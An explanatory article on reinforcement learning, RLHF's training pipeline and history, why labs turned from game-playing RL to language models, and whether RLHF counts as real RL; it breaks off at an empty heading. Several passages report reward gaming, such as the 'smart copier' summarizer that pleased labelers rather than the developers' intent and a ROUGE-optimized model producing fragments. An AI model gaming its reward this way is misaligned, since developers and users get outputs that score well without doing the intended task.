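# Reinforcement learning after GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and whether RLHF is real reinforcement learning

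## How reinforcement learning and language model training work

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned more. In the second half of the 2010s it produced some of the best-known results in artificial intelligence. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat top human players of the board game Go in 2016, and OpenAI Five mastered the video game Dota 2. Much of the field's attention then shifted to large language models, which learn mostly by predicting text, especially after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. The training of ChatGPT, released in late 2022, still included a stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Since 2024 developers have also used RL on a large scale to train models that reason through problems before answering. Researchers still disagree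 about whether RLHF is reinforcement learning in any meaningful sense, and about whether language models need it at all.

### A game of Go as a decision process

The standard formal model of RL is the Markov decision process (MDP). Sutton and Barto (2018) describe it as a loop between an agent and an environment in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook. The agent makes the decisions, and the environment is everything the agent cannot change at will. At each step, the agent observes a state and picks an action, and the environment returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number.

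In Go, the state is the position on the board plus any history the rules make relevant, because Go forbids some repetitions of earlier positions. "Markov" means that the state must contain everything about the past that affects the future. The action is one legal move. The transition, from one player's side, includes the opponent's reply, so the same move in the same position can lead to different boards. An MDP handles this with a probability for each possible next state and reward, given the current state and action. The natural reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the end.

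A policy gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$, written $\pi(a \mid s)$. The return is the sum of the rewards from some point until the end of the game, so in Go it is +1 or −1. Many applications multiply later rewards by a discount factor below 1, which makes early rewards worth more than late ones. The aim of RL is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

Sutton and Barto advise against rewarding the agent for steps along the way, such as capturing stones. Their example is chess, where an agent rewarded for taking pieces may find ways to take them and lose the game. They write that the reward should convey "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". Much of the later dispute over RLHF goes back to this advice.

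Learning from such a reward is hard for two reasons. First, nobody tells the agent which move was right, so it has to explore by trying moves whose value it does not know, including some that its current policy rates as poor. Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) points out that training has nothing to reinforce until the system succeeds some of the time. A Go program can get these early successes by playing against a copy of itself, since one side wins even when both play at random. Second, a game may run to 200 moves or more and yield one number at the end. Working out which of those moves deserve the credit is called the credit assignment problem.

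Policy gradient methods deal with both difficulties in a blunt way that works surprisingly well. The program plays a batch of games with its current policy, looks at who won, and adjusts the policy so that moves from won games become more probable and moves from lost games less probable. Then it plays another batch. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of a textbook on language model training, puts the whole family into one line, given here with the size of the step written out:

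$$\theta_{\text{new}} \;=\; \theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha \, G \, \nabla_{\theta} \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights of the neural network that computes the policy $\pi$, and $\alpha$ is a small positive number that sets the step size. The gradient term at the end is the direction to move the weights to make action $a$ more likely in state $s$. The factor $G$ is a score for how well things went. A positive score moves the weights in that direction, and a negative score moves them the opposite way. The environment's transition probabilities do not depend on $\theta$, so they drop out of the derivative. The program can therefore learn by playing, without a model of how its opponent will reply.

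Credit assignment here is crude. If $G$ is just the result of the game, the update raises the probability of every move in a won game, including blunders. The method relies on blunders being more common in lost games, so that the updates average out in the right direction over enough games. Most versions reduce the noise by subtracting a baseline, such as the average result, so that only better-than-usual outcomes count as good. This doesn't change the expected direction of the update. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which was used to train OpenAI Five and later the first RLHF language models, also limits how much one batch of data can change the policy.

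### One prompt through the stages of training

A language model takes text and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To write, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats. So a language model is already a policy in the formal sense used in reinforcement learning. Training stages differ in the signal used to adjust these probabilities.

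Pretraining trains a model on trillions of tokens of existing text, including web pages, books and code, and raises the probability of each token that actually came next. The result is a base model. Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example using Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model continues with "George W. Bush, the governor of Florida in 2006 was Jeb Bush" and then moves on to an executive order, an internet gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar of 2009. The output includes the right answer but continues past it, because the model is continuing the prompt as if it were text on a web page.

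Pretraining also gives the later RL stages a model that sometimes produces helpful answers, which rewards can then make more frequent. A program that emitted random tokens would practically never produce a helpful answer, so RL would have almost nothing to reward.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or instruction tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers to prompts. The loss function is the same as in pretraining, but the data are different and only the answer's tokens are counted, so the model learns to reply to questions rather than write them. The best-documented early case is InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, collected example answers for some 13,000 prompts, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. After such training,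 a model given the prompt about 2006 would probably name George W. Bush and stop.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) notes that training a model to imitate examples does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as choosing a different synonym. This training also pulls the model towards every example in the set, including the poor ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, adds that people often find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one.

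RLHF builds on that. Suppose the fine-tuned model produces two answers to the prompt about 2006. One is just the name. The other is a full sentence with the dates of Bush's two terms. A labeler prefers the second. From many such choices, developers train a reward model, which is usually a copy of the language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. The link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

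$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) \;=\; \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

In this formula $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the answer that the labeler preferred, $y_l$ the other answer and $r$ the score. If the fuller answer scores 1.2 and the bare name 0.2, the formula gives a probability of about 73% that a labeler prefers the fuller one. If the scores are equal, it gives 50%. Training adjusts the reward model until its probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Chess ratings work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting each player's chance of winning. In both cases only the gaps matter, so adding five points to every answer's score would leave all the predictions unchanged.

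Training the reward model is ordinary supervised learning, and it can't be very accurate because people often disagree about which answer is better. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to rank between four and nine answers for each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The reward models predicted the preferred answer about 70% of the time when tested on labelers whose choices weren't used in training.

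Only the last stage uses RL. The model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a policy gradient method raises or lowers the probabilities of the tokens in each answer. No human looks at these answers during training. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

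where $D$ is the set of prompts, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this stage. The second term is the KL penalty. Its average over sampled answers is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. If training has made some answer ten times as probable as it was at the start, the charge for that answer is $\beta$ times the logarithm of ten, or 0.23 points when $\beta$ is 0.1. A change of that size pays only if the reward model scores the answer enough above the alternatives.

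Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It preserves some exploration by keeping the policy from collapsing onto a single answer. It also keeps the policy's outputs close to the text the reward model was trained on, because its scores are unreliable on other text. A Go program doesn't need the second safeguard, because the rules of Go determine the winner of a strange game as reliably as that of a normal one.

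For InstructGPT, this stage used 31,000 prompts and PPO. Each episode consisted of one prompt, one response and one reward, which Ouyang and colleagues call a "bandit environment", a decision problem with a single step. Training for the final models also included some ordinary pretraining text, because RLHF alone had lowered scores on several public language tests. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 85% of the time. That figure reflects the whole pipeline, including SFT, so it does not show how much the RL stage contributed.

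### Where RLHF came from

Researchers were training agents on human ratings by 2008, but the modern form dates from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind. The paper addressed how to train agents when nobody can write down the reward. Its agents were simulated robots and players of Atari video games, not language models. A person watched pairs of clips of an agent's behavior, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip in each pair. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and, at the same time, used its rewards to train the agent.

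With 700 comparisons, the agents nearly matched ordinary RL with the true reward on eight robot tasks. Atari games were harder, and results with 5,500 comparisons ranged from beating ordinary RL on one driving game to failing to get past the first level of Q*bert. The most persuasive demonstration was a one-legged robot that learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. Human feedback covered under 1% of the agents' interactions with their environments, which made it affordable. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

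"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also reports what happened when the feedback stopped early. In some runs, the reward model saw only comparisons from the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, which led to very long rallies. The agent had maximized its reward, but that reward covered only the defensive half of the game.

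*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to text, using a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Labelers chose the best of four continuations. For simple matters of style, 5,000 choices were enough, and people preferred the tuned model's vividly descriptive passages to the original model's 86% of the time. But for summaries, 60,000 choices produced what the paper calls a "smart copier", a model whose skill lay in choosing which sentences to copy from the source. It copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles.

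Labelers preferred the copied summaries to the human-written reference summaries 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news. Copying kept the summaries accurate, and the instructions had told labelers to penalize inaccuracy without mentioning copying. Ziegler and colleagues also suspected that some labelers checked for copying because it was a quick way to confirm that a summary was true. The policy had learned to satisfy the labelers rather than do what the researchers wanted.

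Stiennon and colleagues tried to close that gap by training and monitoring their labelers closely. They moved to larger, GPT-3-style models and collected about 65,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Labelers preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to the reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only with supervised learning. Some of the advantage came from the RLHF models' longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered their preference rates by roughly five percentage points, but labelers still preferred the larger, 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries to the references about 65% of the time. This is much better evidence than the previous year's 96%.

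InstructGPT applied the same method to customers' requests, whatever the task. When OpenAI later announced ChatGPT, it said it had trained the model using the InstructGPT method, with slight differences in how it collected the data.

### What "real" reinforcement learning could mean

This history leaves three questions open. How far did RL fall from prominence after GPT-3, and why? Is RLHF really reinforcement learning? Could training on a good enough set of example instructions and answers replace RLHF?

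It is hard to settle whether RLHF is real reinforcement learning because people use at least four different tests, and a method can pass one and fail another.

- Sequential decisions. In an MDP an action changes the state that the agent faces next, and credit has to travel back over many steps. Go is plainly like this. RLHF is harder to place. Stiennon and colleagues treated every token as a time step, yet the reward model scored only the finished summary.

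- Exploration. The system has to generate its own attempts and learn from how they turn out. RLHF does sample fresh answers from the model. But it starts from a model that is already competent, and the KL penalty holds it near that starting point.

- A reward that is the true goal. Winning is what a Go player wants. A reward model's score is an estimate of what certain labelers would choose, and the smart copiers show how far that can lie from what the developers were after.

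- Gains beyond imitation. AlphaGo ended up stronger than top human players. Imitation gives no obvious route to that, and it can fall short even of its own examples, because a small mistake leads into situations that the examples never covered. Understanding AI describes a neural network that learned a kart-racing game by copying a human player: it drove well for a few seconds, drifted to the side of the track and fell off, having rarely seen anyone recover from such a position. For language models this test is awkward to apply. Summaries that people prefer to human-written ones look like a pass, but Ziegler and colleagues got that result from a model that mostly copied.

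## Why AI laboratories moved away from reinforcement learning after GPT-3

Between 2016 and 2019, DeepMind and OpenAI built their reputations largely on programs that learned to play games. By the end of 2020, OpenAI had stopped work on robotics, its other large RL effort, and was selling access to GPT-3, which had learned by predicting text. People who worked on RL in those years have given different explanations for the change, some at the time and some much later, but they mostly agree that RL was expensive and hard to get working. It is less certain whether RL lost its place in the field, and the answer depends a good deal on what one counts.

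### What the game-playing projects achieved and cost

AlphaGo relied on imitation more than its reputation suggests. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016) describes how Silver, Huang and colleagues first trained a network to copy human players, using about 30 million positions from an online Go server. This took around three weeks on 50 graphics chips (GPUs). They then trained the network with RL for one day on the same hardware by having it play earlier versions of itself, and the resulting player beat the original in more than 80% of games. They spent another week training a second network on the RL player's games to estimate who would win from a given position.

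During a match, a search program used these networks to look ahead. The search worked better with move suggestions from the imitator than from the stronger RL player, perhaps because human moves were more varied. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced the following year, used no human games. It started from random play and the rules of chess, Go or the Japanese game shogi. It played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, which was possible only because 5,000 of Google's specialized chips generated the games in parallel. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, then a leading chess program, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. This is one of the clearest cases of RL going beyond imitation.

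Video games took longer. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) again began with imitation when they built AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, training it on 971,000 recorded human games. Imitation alone put the program above 84% of ranked players. They then trained a group of agents against one another for 44 days, using 32 of Google's chips for each agent, and the result ranked above 99.8% of players.

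OpenAI Five learned Dota 2 without data from human games. A match lasts about 45 minutes and involves about 20,000 decisions per character. The team rewarded the program for things like collecting resources and staying alive, so that it didn't have to learn from the final result alone. This goes against Sutton and Barto's advice to reward only the goal. After ten months of training and the equivalent of about 45,000 years of play, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions 2–0 in April 2019. The match allowed only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters.

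Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) estimated that training OpenAI Five took about 770 petaflop/s-days of computation, where one petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day. GPT-3, a year later, took about 3,640, nearly five times as much. OpenAI Five could only play Dota, whereas GPT-3 could translate, answer questions or write simple code when given a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had trained it separately for any of these tasks.

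OpenAI had chosen Dota partly because success there would be hard to dismiss, according to Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder who led the company's robotics team. In a Weights & Biases podcast interview, *What could make AI conscious?*, he recalled that Elon Musk suggested the game. Zaremba said researchers had been teaching simulated humanoids to walk for years, but none of it worked on real robots, whereas Dota had human professionals who devoted their lives to the game and would try to win. Playing against them was a reasonable way to prove that a method works, but less obviously a way to build something useful.

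### Complaints from inside the field

Some RL researchers were unhappy with RL well before GPT-3. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) is the best-known complaint. Alex Irpan was applying RL to robots at the time and expected it to work eventually. But when people asked him whether RL could solve their problem, he told them it couldn't, and he thought that answer was right at least 70% of the time.

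Irpan's first complaint was that the methods needed too much experience. On a set of 57 Atari games, the best system of the time took about 18 million frames per game, or 83 hours of play, to match typical human performance. Most people pick up these games in a few minutes. The previous record was 70 million frames, and DeepMind's original Atari system still hadn't matched human performance after 200 million. Simulated robots learning to run and jump over obstacles needed roughly 6,400 hours of processor time. A computer can easily generate that much experience in a game, but Irpan worried that this isn't true of most real problems.

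Other methods also often did better than RL. Off-the-shelf search beat the original RL system for Atari games, and a planning method running on 2012 hardware controlled simulated robots about as well as RL did. Irpan admitted that the comparison was unfair, because these methods could use a perfect simulator while planning, but that may not matter to someone who just wants a working robot. Boston Dynamics, the robotics company that people mentioned to him most often, mainly used classical control methods.

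The reward was another problem. In one of Irpan's examples, researchers at Salesforce trained a model to write summaries and used RL to raise its score on ROUGE, an automatic measure of how much a summary overlaps with a human-written one. The score went up, but the summaries turned into fragments such as "In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." The researchers ended up using a different model. This was in 2017, two years before Ziegler and colleagues published their results with human choices, and it helps explain why a learned reward seemed worth the effort.

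Even with a sensible reward, a program could learn poor behavior. In one of Irpan's examples, a simulated two-legged robot rewarded for moving forward quickly ended up on its back, pushing itself along. Irpan guessed that the program first learned that falling forward earned more than standing still, then that a backflip earned a little more, and that after that, moving upside down was easier to learn than getting up and running. Results also depended on luck. Irpan ran one program ten times on a simple pendulum task, changing only the random numbers it started from. Three runs failed, which he wrote still counted as working by the standards of the field.

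Pretraining a language model avoids most of these problems. The text already exists, every token gives the model something to learn from, and nobody has to design a reward. Irpan's essay doesn't make this comparison. It came out two years before GPT-3, which makes it more useful as evidence, since Irpan couldn't have fitted his complaints to what happened later.

Joseph Suarez, who develops a free RL library called PufferLib, puts more of the blame on how academics did their research. *Reinforcement Learning Is Hitting Its Inflection Point* (2025) recommends his essay *The Tragedy of Reinforcement Learning* on the field's troubles and the way out of them. Suarez also explains his diagnosis in *PufferLib 3.0*, a post on the blog of his company, PufferAI. RL results depend heavily on hyperparameters, the settings researchers pick before training, such as the size of each update. Finding good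 settings can take hundreds of runs, and researchers couldn't do that many because the standard test environments were slow and academic budgets were small. A paper might then report that a new algorithm beat an old one by 20% when the choice of settings alone could make a threefold difference.

If an Atari game runs at 1,000 steps a second on one processor core, as Suarez supposes, a billion steps take over eleven days. PufferLib's fastest environments now train at up to four million steps a second on one consumer graphics card, and at that speed a billion steps take about four minutes. Suarez adds that academia treated many of the people who built faster environments so badly that they left, and he counts himself among them. He has a stake in this argument, since his company sells help with RL, and this is one person's account of who left and why.

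*On RL Stagnation*, another blog post, accepts only part of this diagnosis. It argues that unequal resources and careless experiments are problems in other fields too, so they can't explain why RL in particular stalled. It gives more weight to wall-clock training time and to the fact that RL researchers often have to build an environment as well as an algorithm.

Suarez's explanation fits universities better than it fits OpenAI or DeepMind, which could afford the runs. Suarez recommends the OpenAI Five paper as the best guide to what works, because it shows a simple algorithm succeeding at large scale. The companies must have had another reason to spend their money differently.

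### Why OpenAI gave up robotics

OpenAI decided to stop its robotics research in October 2020, about five months after it published the GPT-3 paper. The decision became public the following year, when Zaremba mentioned it in the podcast interview. The team's main achievement was a robotic hand that could manipulate a Rubik's Cube. VentureBeat reported that the hand had learned from the equivalent of 13,000 years of experience and solved the cube about 20% to 60% of the time. It could also recover when researchers tied its fingers together or put a glove on it.

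Zaremba blamed a lack of data. He told Weights & Biases that the company's methods, including RL, worked extremely well wherever data was plentiful, but that robotics didn't have enough. The team had expected to go very far with RL and self-generated data. He had since come to believe that pretraining gives a model "100X cheaper IQ points", and that other techniques could follow it. The "100X" is a figure of speech, and nobody seems to have measured it.

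Zaremba thought a powerful video model might one day do for robots what GPT-3 had done for text. But video takes far more computation than text, and a large video model might be too slow to control a robot in real time. OpenAI preferred projects where it had to solve only one or two problems at once. Zaremba still believed in the team's approach, and said a robotics company would probably have carried on with the work.

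Money probably mattered too, although Zaremba didn't give it as a reason. VentureBeat pointed out that robotics is expensive and that OpenAI had taken a billion dollars from Microsoft, which wanted technology it could sell. By early 2021, more than 300 apps were using GPT-3.

In its official statement, however, OpenAI said that it had moved the robotics team to other projects because approaches such as RL with human feedback "lead to faster progress in our reinforcement learning research". OpenAI was therefore giving up its most visible remaining RL project partly in favour of RLHF, which it also described as RL. Zaremba said in the interview that the work on human feedback had started as safety research and then turned out to make models more capable as well.

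Andrej Karpathy, who was at OpenAI in its early years, was harsher about the games. In a 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he called the period when everyone did RL on games "a bit of a misstep" and said OpenAI had made the same mistake as the rest of the field. He had doubted at the time that games would lead to general intelligence. He wanted an agent that could do an accountant's work, and in his own project at OpenAI he tried to train an agent to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse.

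That project also failed. Karpathy explained that an untrained agent pressing keys and clicking at random almost never completes a task on a web page, so RL has nothing to reinforce. He said the agent lacked the "power of representation" that a network gets from pretraining. Developers now build agents that use computers on top of language models, and some of them work. On this account, the researchers' mistake was trying RL before they had a model worth applying it to.

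Patel raised an objection that he attributed to Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard RL textbook: animals learn from the world without reading anything first, so a machine might do the same. Karpathy answered that animals don't start from nothing. A zebra can run within minutes of birth because much of that ability comes from evolution. He regards pretraining as a crude substitute for evolution, and the only one that engineers know how to build. Patel replied that evolution passes on a way of learning more than it does knowledge, and Karpathy agreed that the comparison is loose.

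The game projects partly support Karpathy's view. AlphaGo and AlphaStar began by imitating people. AlphaZero and OpenAI Five managed without imitation because a computer can easily play millions of games and even a random player sometimes wins. An agent using a web page has neither advantage, and one controlling a robot hand has very little of either. Karpathy was speaking in 2025, after language models had proved successful, but Zaremba gave similar reasoning much closer to the time of the decision.

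### Could prediction replace reinforcement learning?

Some researchers went further and asked whether systems needed RL at all. They could point to a 2016 lecture in which Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, compared intelligence to a cake, with unsupervised learning as the bulk of it, supervised learning as the icing and RL as the cherry on top. He used "unsupervised learning" to mean learning to predict parts of the data from other parts, as language models do with text.

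LeCun's cake analogy compared how much information each kind of learning provides. He estimated that RL gives a system a few bits of feedback once in a while, that human labels give between ten and 10,000 bits per example, and that prediction gives millions. His numbers for prediction were for images and video, and text carries less, but the contrast still holds. The result of a Go game provides at most one bit if draws are impossible, and it arrives after about 200 moves, while a language model reading 200 tokens gets a correction at every token.

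GPT-3 made it natural to ask whether prediction could also do the cherry's job. *Decision Transformer* (2021), by Chen, Lu and colleagues, was the best-known attempt. Its starting point is a fixed collection of past episodes, good and bad, with no new attempts during training. For each step $t$ in an episode, the researchers compute the return from that step to the end, which they call the return-to-go, $\hat{R}_t$. They then write the episode out as a sequence, much like a sentence:

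$$\hat{R}_1,\, s_1,\, a_1,\; \hat{R}_2,\, s_2,\, a_2,\; \dots$$

where $s$ is a state and $a$ an action. A network of the same type as GPT reads the most recent part of the sequence and learns to predict each action from what comes before it. This is ordinary supervised learning. The model learns what kind of action tends to appear in episodes that went on to earn 90 points, and what kind in episodes that earned 5.

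To use the trained model, the user chooses a high target score, such as 90. The software puts the target first in the sequence, adds the current state, and has the model predict an action. If that action earns 10 points, the software lowers the target to 80 and has the model predict the next action. The model only continues a sequence that begins with a high score. It never estimates how valuable a state is, and it is not trained to increase reward.

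This worked better than many people expected. One test, purely of credit assignment, had three rooms. The agent had to pick up a key in the first, cross an empty second room and open a door in the third, with a reward only at the end. Trained on 10,000 episodes of random wandering, the model opened the door about 95% of the time, while a leading method for RL on fixed data managed about 13%. But a much simpler approach, imitating only the successful episodes, did just as well as the model. Results on four Atari games were mixed. The model did better than the same RL method on Breakout but far worse on Q*bert.

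The approach works poorly when outcomes depend on luck. Suppose an agent can take a safe action worth 1 point, or a gamble that wins 10 or loses 15 with equal chances. The gamble loses 2.5 points on average, but every episode in the data that earned 10 points contains it, so a model asked for 10 points will gamble every time. The model can't separate skill from luck. Paster, McIlraith and Ba analysed this failure in *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022). A method that estimates the average value of each action, as much of standard RL does, would choose the safe one.

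Eric Jang, a robotics researcher at Google, made the broader case in a 2021 essay, *Just Ask for Generalization*. He argued that large networks generalize well when they learn from large and varied data, and that supervised learning makes it easy to train them on such data. RL algorithms tend to be much harder to scale up in this way. So instead of optimizing a policy directly, one could train a model on behavior of every quality, labeled by how good each example is, and then ask it for behavior better than any in its training data. This last step is the weak point, because training on poor and average play doesn't guarantee that a model can extrapolate to excellent play, and the Atari results were only somewhat encouraging.

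The Atari episodes used to train *Decision Transformer* came from an RL agent trained in the ordinary way with DeepMind's methods. Much of the data for Gato, a 2022 DeepMind model that used a single network to play games, caption images and control a robot arm, also came from RL agents. The final models learned by prediction, but RL had already done some of the exploring that produced their data. Suarez says flatly on PufferAI's blog that learning from a fixed collection of episodes isn't RL, because the policy has no control over the data it learns from. If RL requires exploration, he is right, and *Decision Transformer* is more an alternative to RL than a new version of it.

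### Did reinforcement learning really decline?

The evidence so far concerns two companies and a handful of essays, but the number of papers gives a different picture. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences, publishes all its submissions, including rejected ones. In *Learning representations of learning representations*, González-Márquez and Kobak (2024) sorted more than 24,000 submissions from 2017 to 2024 into topics by their author-supplied keywords. RL was the largest topic, with 1,266 papers, while large language models had 538.

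This comparison overstates RL's lead, though, because González-Márquez and Kobak had a separate topic called "language models", which included machine translation and question answering and had 802 papers. The two language topics together had 1,340 papers, slightly more than RL. But offline, multi-agent and model-based RL were also separate topics, and adding them brings RL to 1,706. Their method could label only 53% of the papers. A total over eight years also can't show a decline, because it combines papers from before GPT-3 with papers from after ChatGPT.

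Yearly figures are more informative. Paper Copilot, a website that collects conference statistics, lists the most common keywords for each year's submissions on pages such as *ICLR 2018 Venue Overview* and *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview*. The table combines the counts for "reinforcement learning" with and without capitals. Authors submit papers in the autumn before the conference, so ICLR 2021 was the first with a submission deadline after GPT-3's release.

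| Conference | Submissions | RL keyword | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2018 | 1,013 | 79 | 7.8% |
| ICLR 2019 | 1,579 | 141 | 8.9% |
| ICLR 2020 | 2,594 | 227 | 8.8% |
| ICLR 2021 | 3,014 | 206 | 6.8% |
| ICLR 2022 | 3,422 | 203 | 5.9% |
| ICLR 2024 | 7,304 | 358 | 4.9% |
| ICLR 2025 | 11,672 | 436 | 3.7% |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,809 | 1,200 | 6.1% |

The share of papers about RL fell by more than half between 2019 and 2025. Because the conference was growing very quickly, the number of RL papers fell only from 227 to 203 in two years and then rose. These counts leave out papers that used only a narrower keyword, such as "offline reinforcement learning", so the true numbers are higher. ICLR (2026) gives slightly lower totals for submissions in 2025 and 2026, but the difference is too small to matter here.

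The early decline in RL's share probably had less to do with language models than with the growth of other topics, such as neural networks for graphs, and the sort of frustration that Irpan described. The share dropped by two percentage points between the 2020 and 2021 conferences, but large language models weren't yet among the most common keywords. They still weren't in 2022, when RL was the most common keyword, ahead of "deep learning". RL also led the keywords at NeurIPS, another major conference, in 2023, according to Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2023 Venue Overview*.

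Keywords for language models became common later, appearing about 400 times in the 2024 submissions and about 1,500 times in 2025. Some papers used more than one of these keywords, so the number of papers is lower, but that can't explain such a large increase. RL's share reached its lowest point in 2025, then recovered sharply in the submissions for 2026, the first conference whose deadline fell after the release of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained largely with RL. The RL keywords don't separate papers on language models from papers on robots or games, so the recovery doesn't show a return to the older kind of research.

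No comparable count exists for the laboratories' priorities, so the evidence is their decisions. OpenAI stopped its Dota project after the 2019 victory and its robotics work a year later, and put its largest training runs into language models. DeepMind changed less. It moved towards scientific problems, above all predicting the shapes of proteins, but kept using RL. In 2022 it published AlphaTensor, which used a descendant of AlphaZero to find faster ways of multiplying matrices. Neither company abandoned RL, but games and robots were no longer priorities at OpenAI, and RL as a whole was no longer the presumed route to general intelligence.

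The match against Lee Sedol had made RL famous outside computer science, and nothing in the next few years drew a comparable audience. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and named RLHF as its training method. Newspapers were soon mentioning the technique, previously known mainly to specialists, in their explanations of how chatbots work. By OpenAI's description, millions of people were now using a product of RL, but not everyone in the field accepted that description. In August 2024 Karpathy wrote, in a post that Willison quoted, that nobody had yet convincingly shown "actual RL" on a language model in an open domain and at scale.

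## Whether RLHF meets the formal definition of reinforcement learning

Karpathy asked for "actual RL", and people have argued about RLHF in much the same terms since ChatGPT came out. PPO is certainly an RL algorithm, but someone could run it on a problem that doesn't need it. Whether RLHF meets the formal definition therefore depends on the kind of decision problem a model faces when it writes an answer that a reward model will score. RL textbooks cover this kind of problem, though it is one of the simpler ones, and much of the disagreement is about whether something so simple should be called RL.

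### Writing an answer as a series of decisions

Suppose the model answers the earlier prompt about the president of the United States in 2006 with "George Bush". In the most direct translation into an MDP, the state is the prompt plus whatever the model has written of its answer, and an action is the next token. The transition always adds that token to the end of the text. The reward is zero until the model emits the token that ends the answer, and then the reward model scores the whole text. RLHF software usually applies no discount, so the return is just that score.

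The state has to include all of the text so far. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that the latest token alone wouldn't satisfy the Markov property. If the state after two steps were only "Bush", it would omit whether the question was about 2006 or 1996, which affects the score.

### Why a whole answer can count as one action

A contextual bandit is a simpler kind of problem, named after slot machines, or one-armed bandits. In each round the player sees a clue (the context), pulls one of the available arms and gets a payout. The choice of arm does not affect the next round. RLHF looks like this if the prompt is the context and each possible answer is an arm.

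The two descriptions turn out to be equivalent. In an MDP, as Lambert explains, the probability of a complete episode $\tau$ is a product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses:

$$p_\pi(\tau) \;=\; \rho_0(s_0)\;\pi(a_0 \mid s_0)\;p(s_1 \mid s_0, a_0)\;\pi(a_1 \mid s_1)\;p(s_2 \mid s_1, a_1)\cdots$$

where $\rho_0$ gives the probability of the starting state, $\pi$ is the policy and $p$ is the transition probability. In Go, the $p$ terms include the opponent's replies. When a model writes text, every $p$ equals 1, so those terms disappear. The starting state is a prompt $x$ from the dataset. That leaves the probability of the prompt times the product of the token probabilities, and this product is the probability of the answer $y$:

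$$\prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;=\; \pi(y \mid x)$$

where $y_{<t}$ means the tokens before $y_t$. If the model gives "George" a probability of 0.5, then "Bush" 0.8 and then the end of the answer 0.9, it produces this answer 36% of the time. One can describe that as three choices in a row or as a single draw from a list of all possible answers. The score comes out the same, since it depends only on the prompt and the finished answer. The KL penalty doesn't cause trouble either, because the charges for the separate tokens add up to the charge for the answer.

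Training doesn't distinguish between the two descriptions either. Cai (2025), in *One Framework to Rule Them All*, works through the policy gradient for a token MDP with certain transitions and arrives back at the one for a bandit. Leaving out the KL penalty and the baseline, it is

$$\nabla_\theta J \;=\; \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x) \,\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\, r(x,y) \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \Big]$$

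where $J$ is the expected score. The middle expression treats the answer as one action. The one on the right goes token by token, but it multiplies every token's term by the same score. If "George Bush" scores well, the update makes both words and the end token more probable, whichever of them deserved it.

Cai thinks the token notation has misled people by making the RLHF objective look identical to that of full RL. Before large language models, researchers who trained translation systems on user feedback called their task a bandit problem, and Cai sees no marked difference between their algorithms and RLHF. OpenAI also used the word "bandit" for InstructGPT. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that this is now the more common description, and *RL in Name Only?* (2025) extends it to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as part of its argument that such training comes close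 to supervised learning.

### What the simpler problem leaves out

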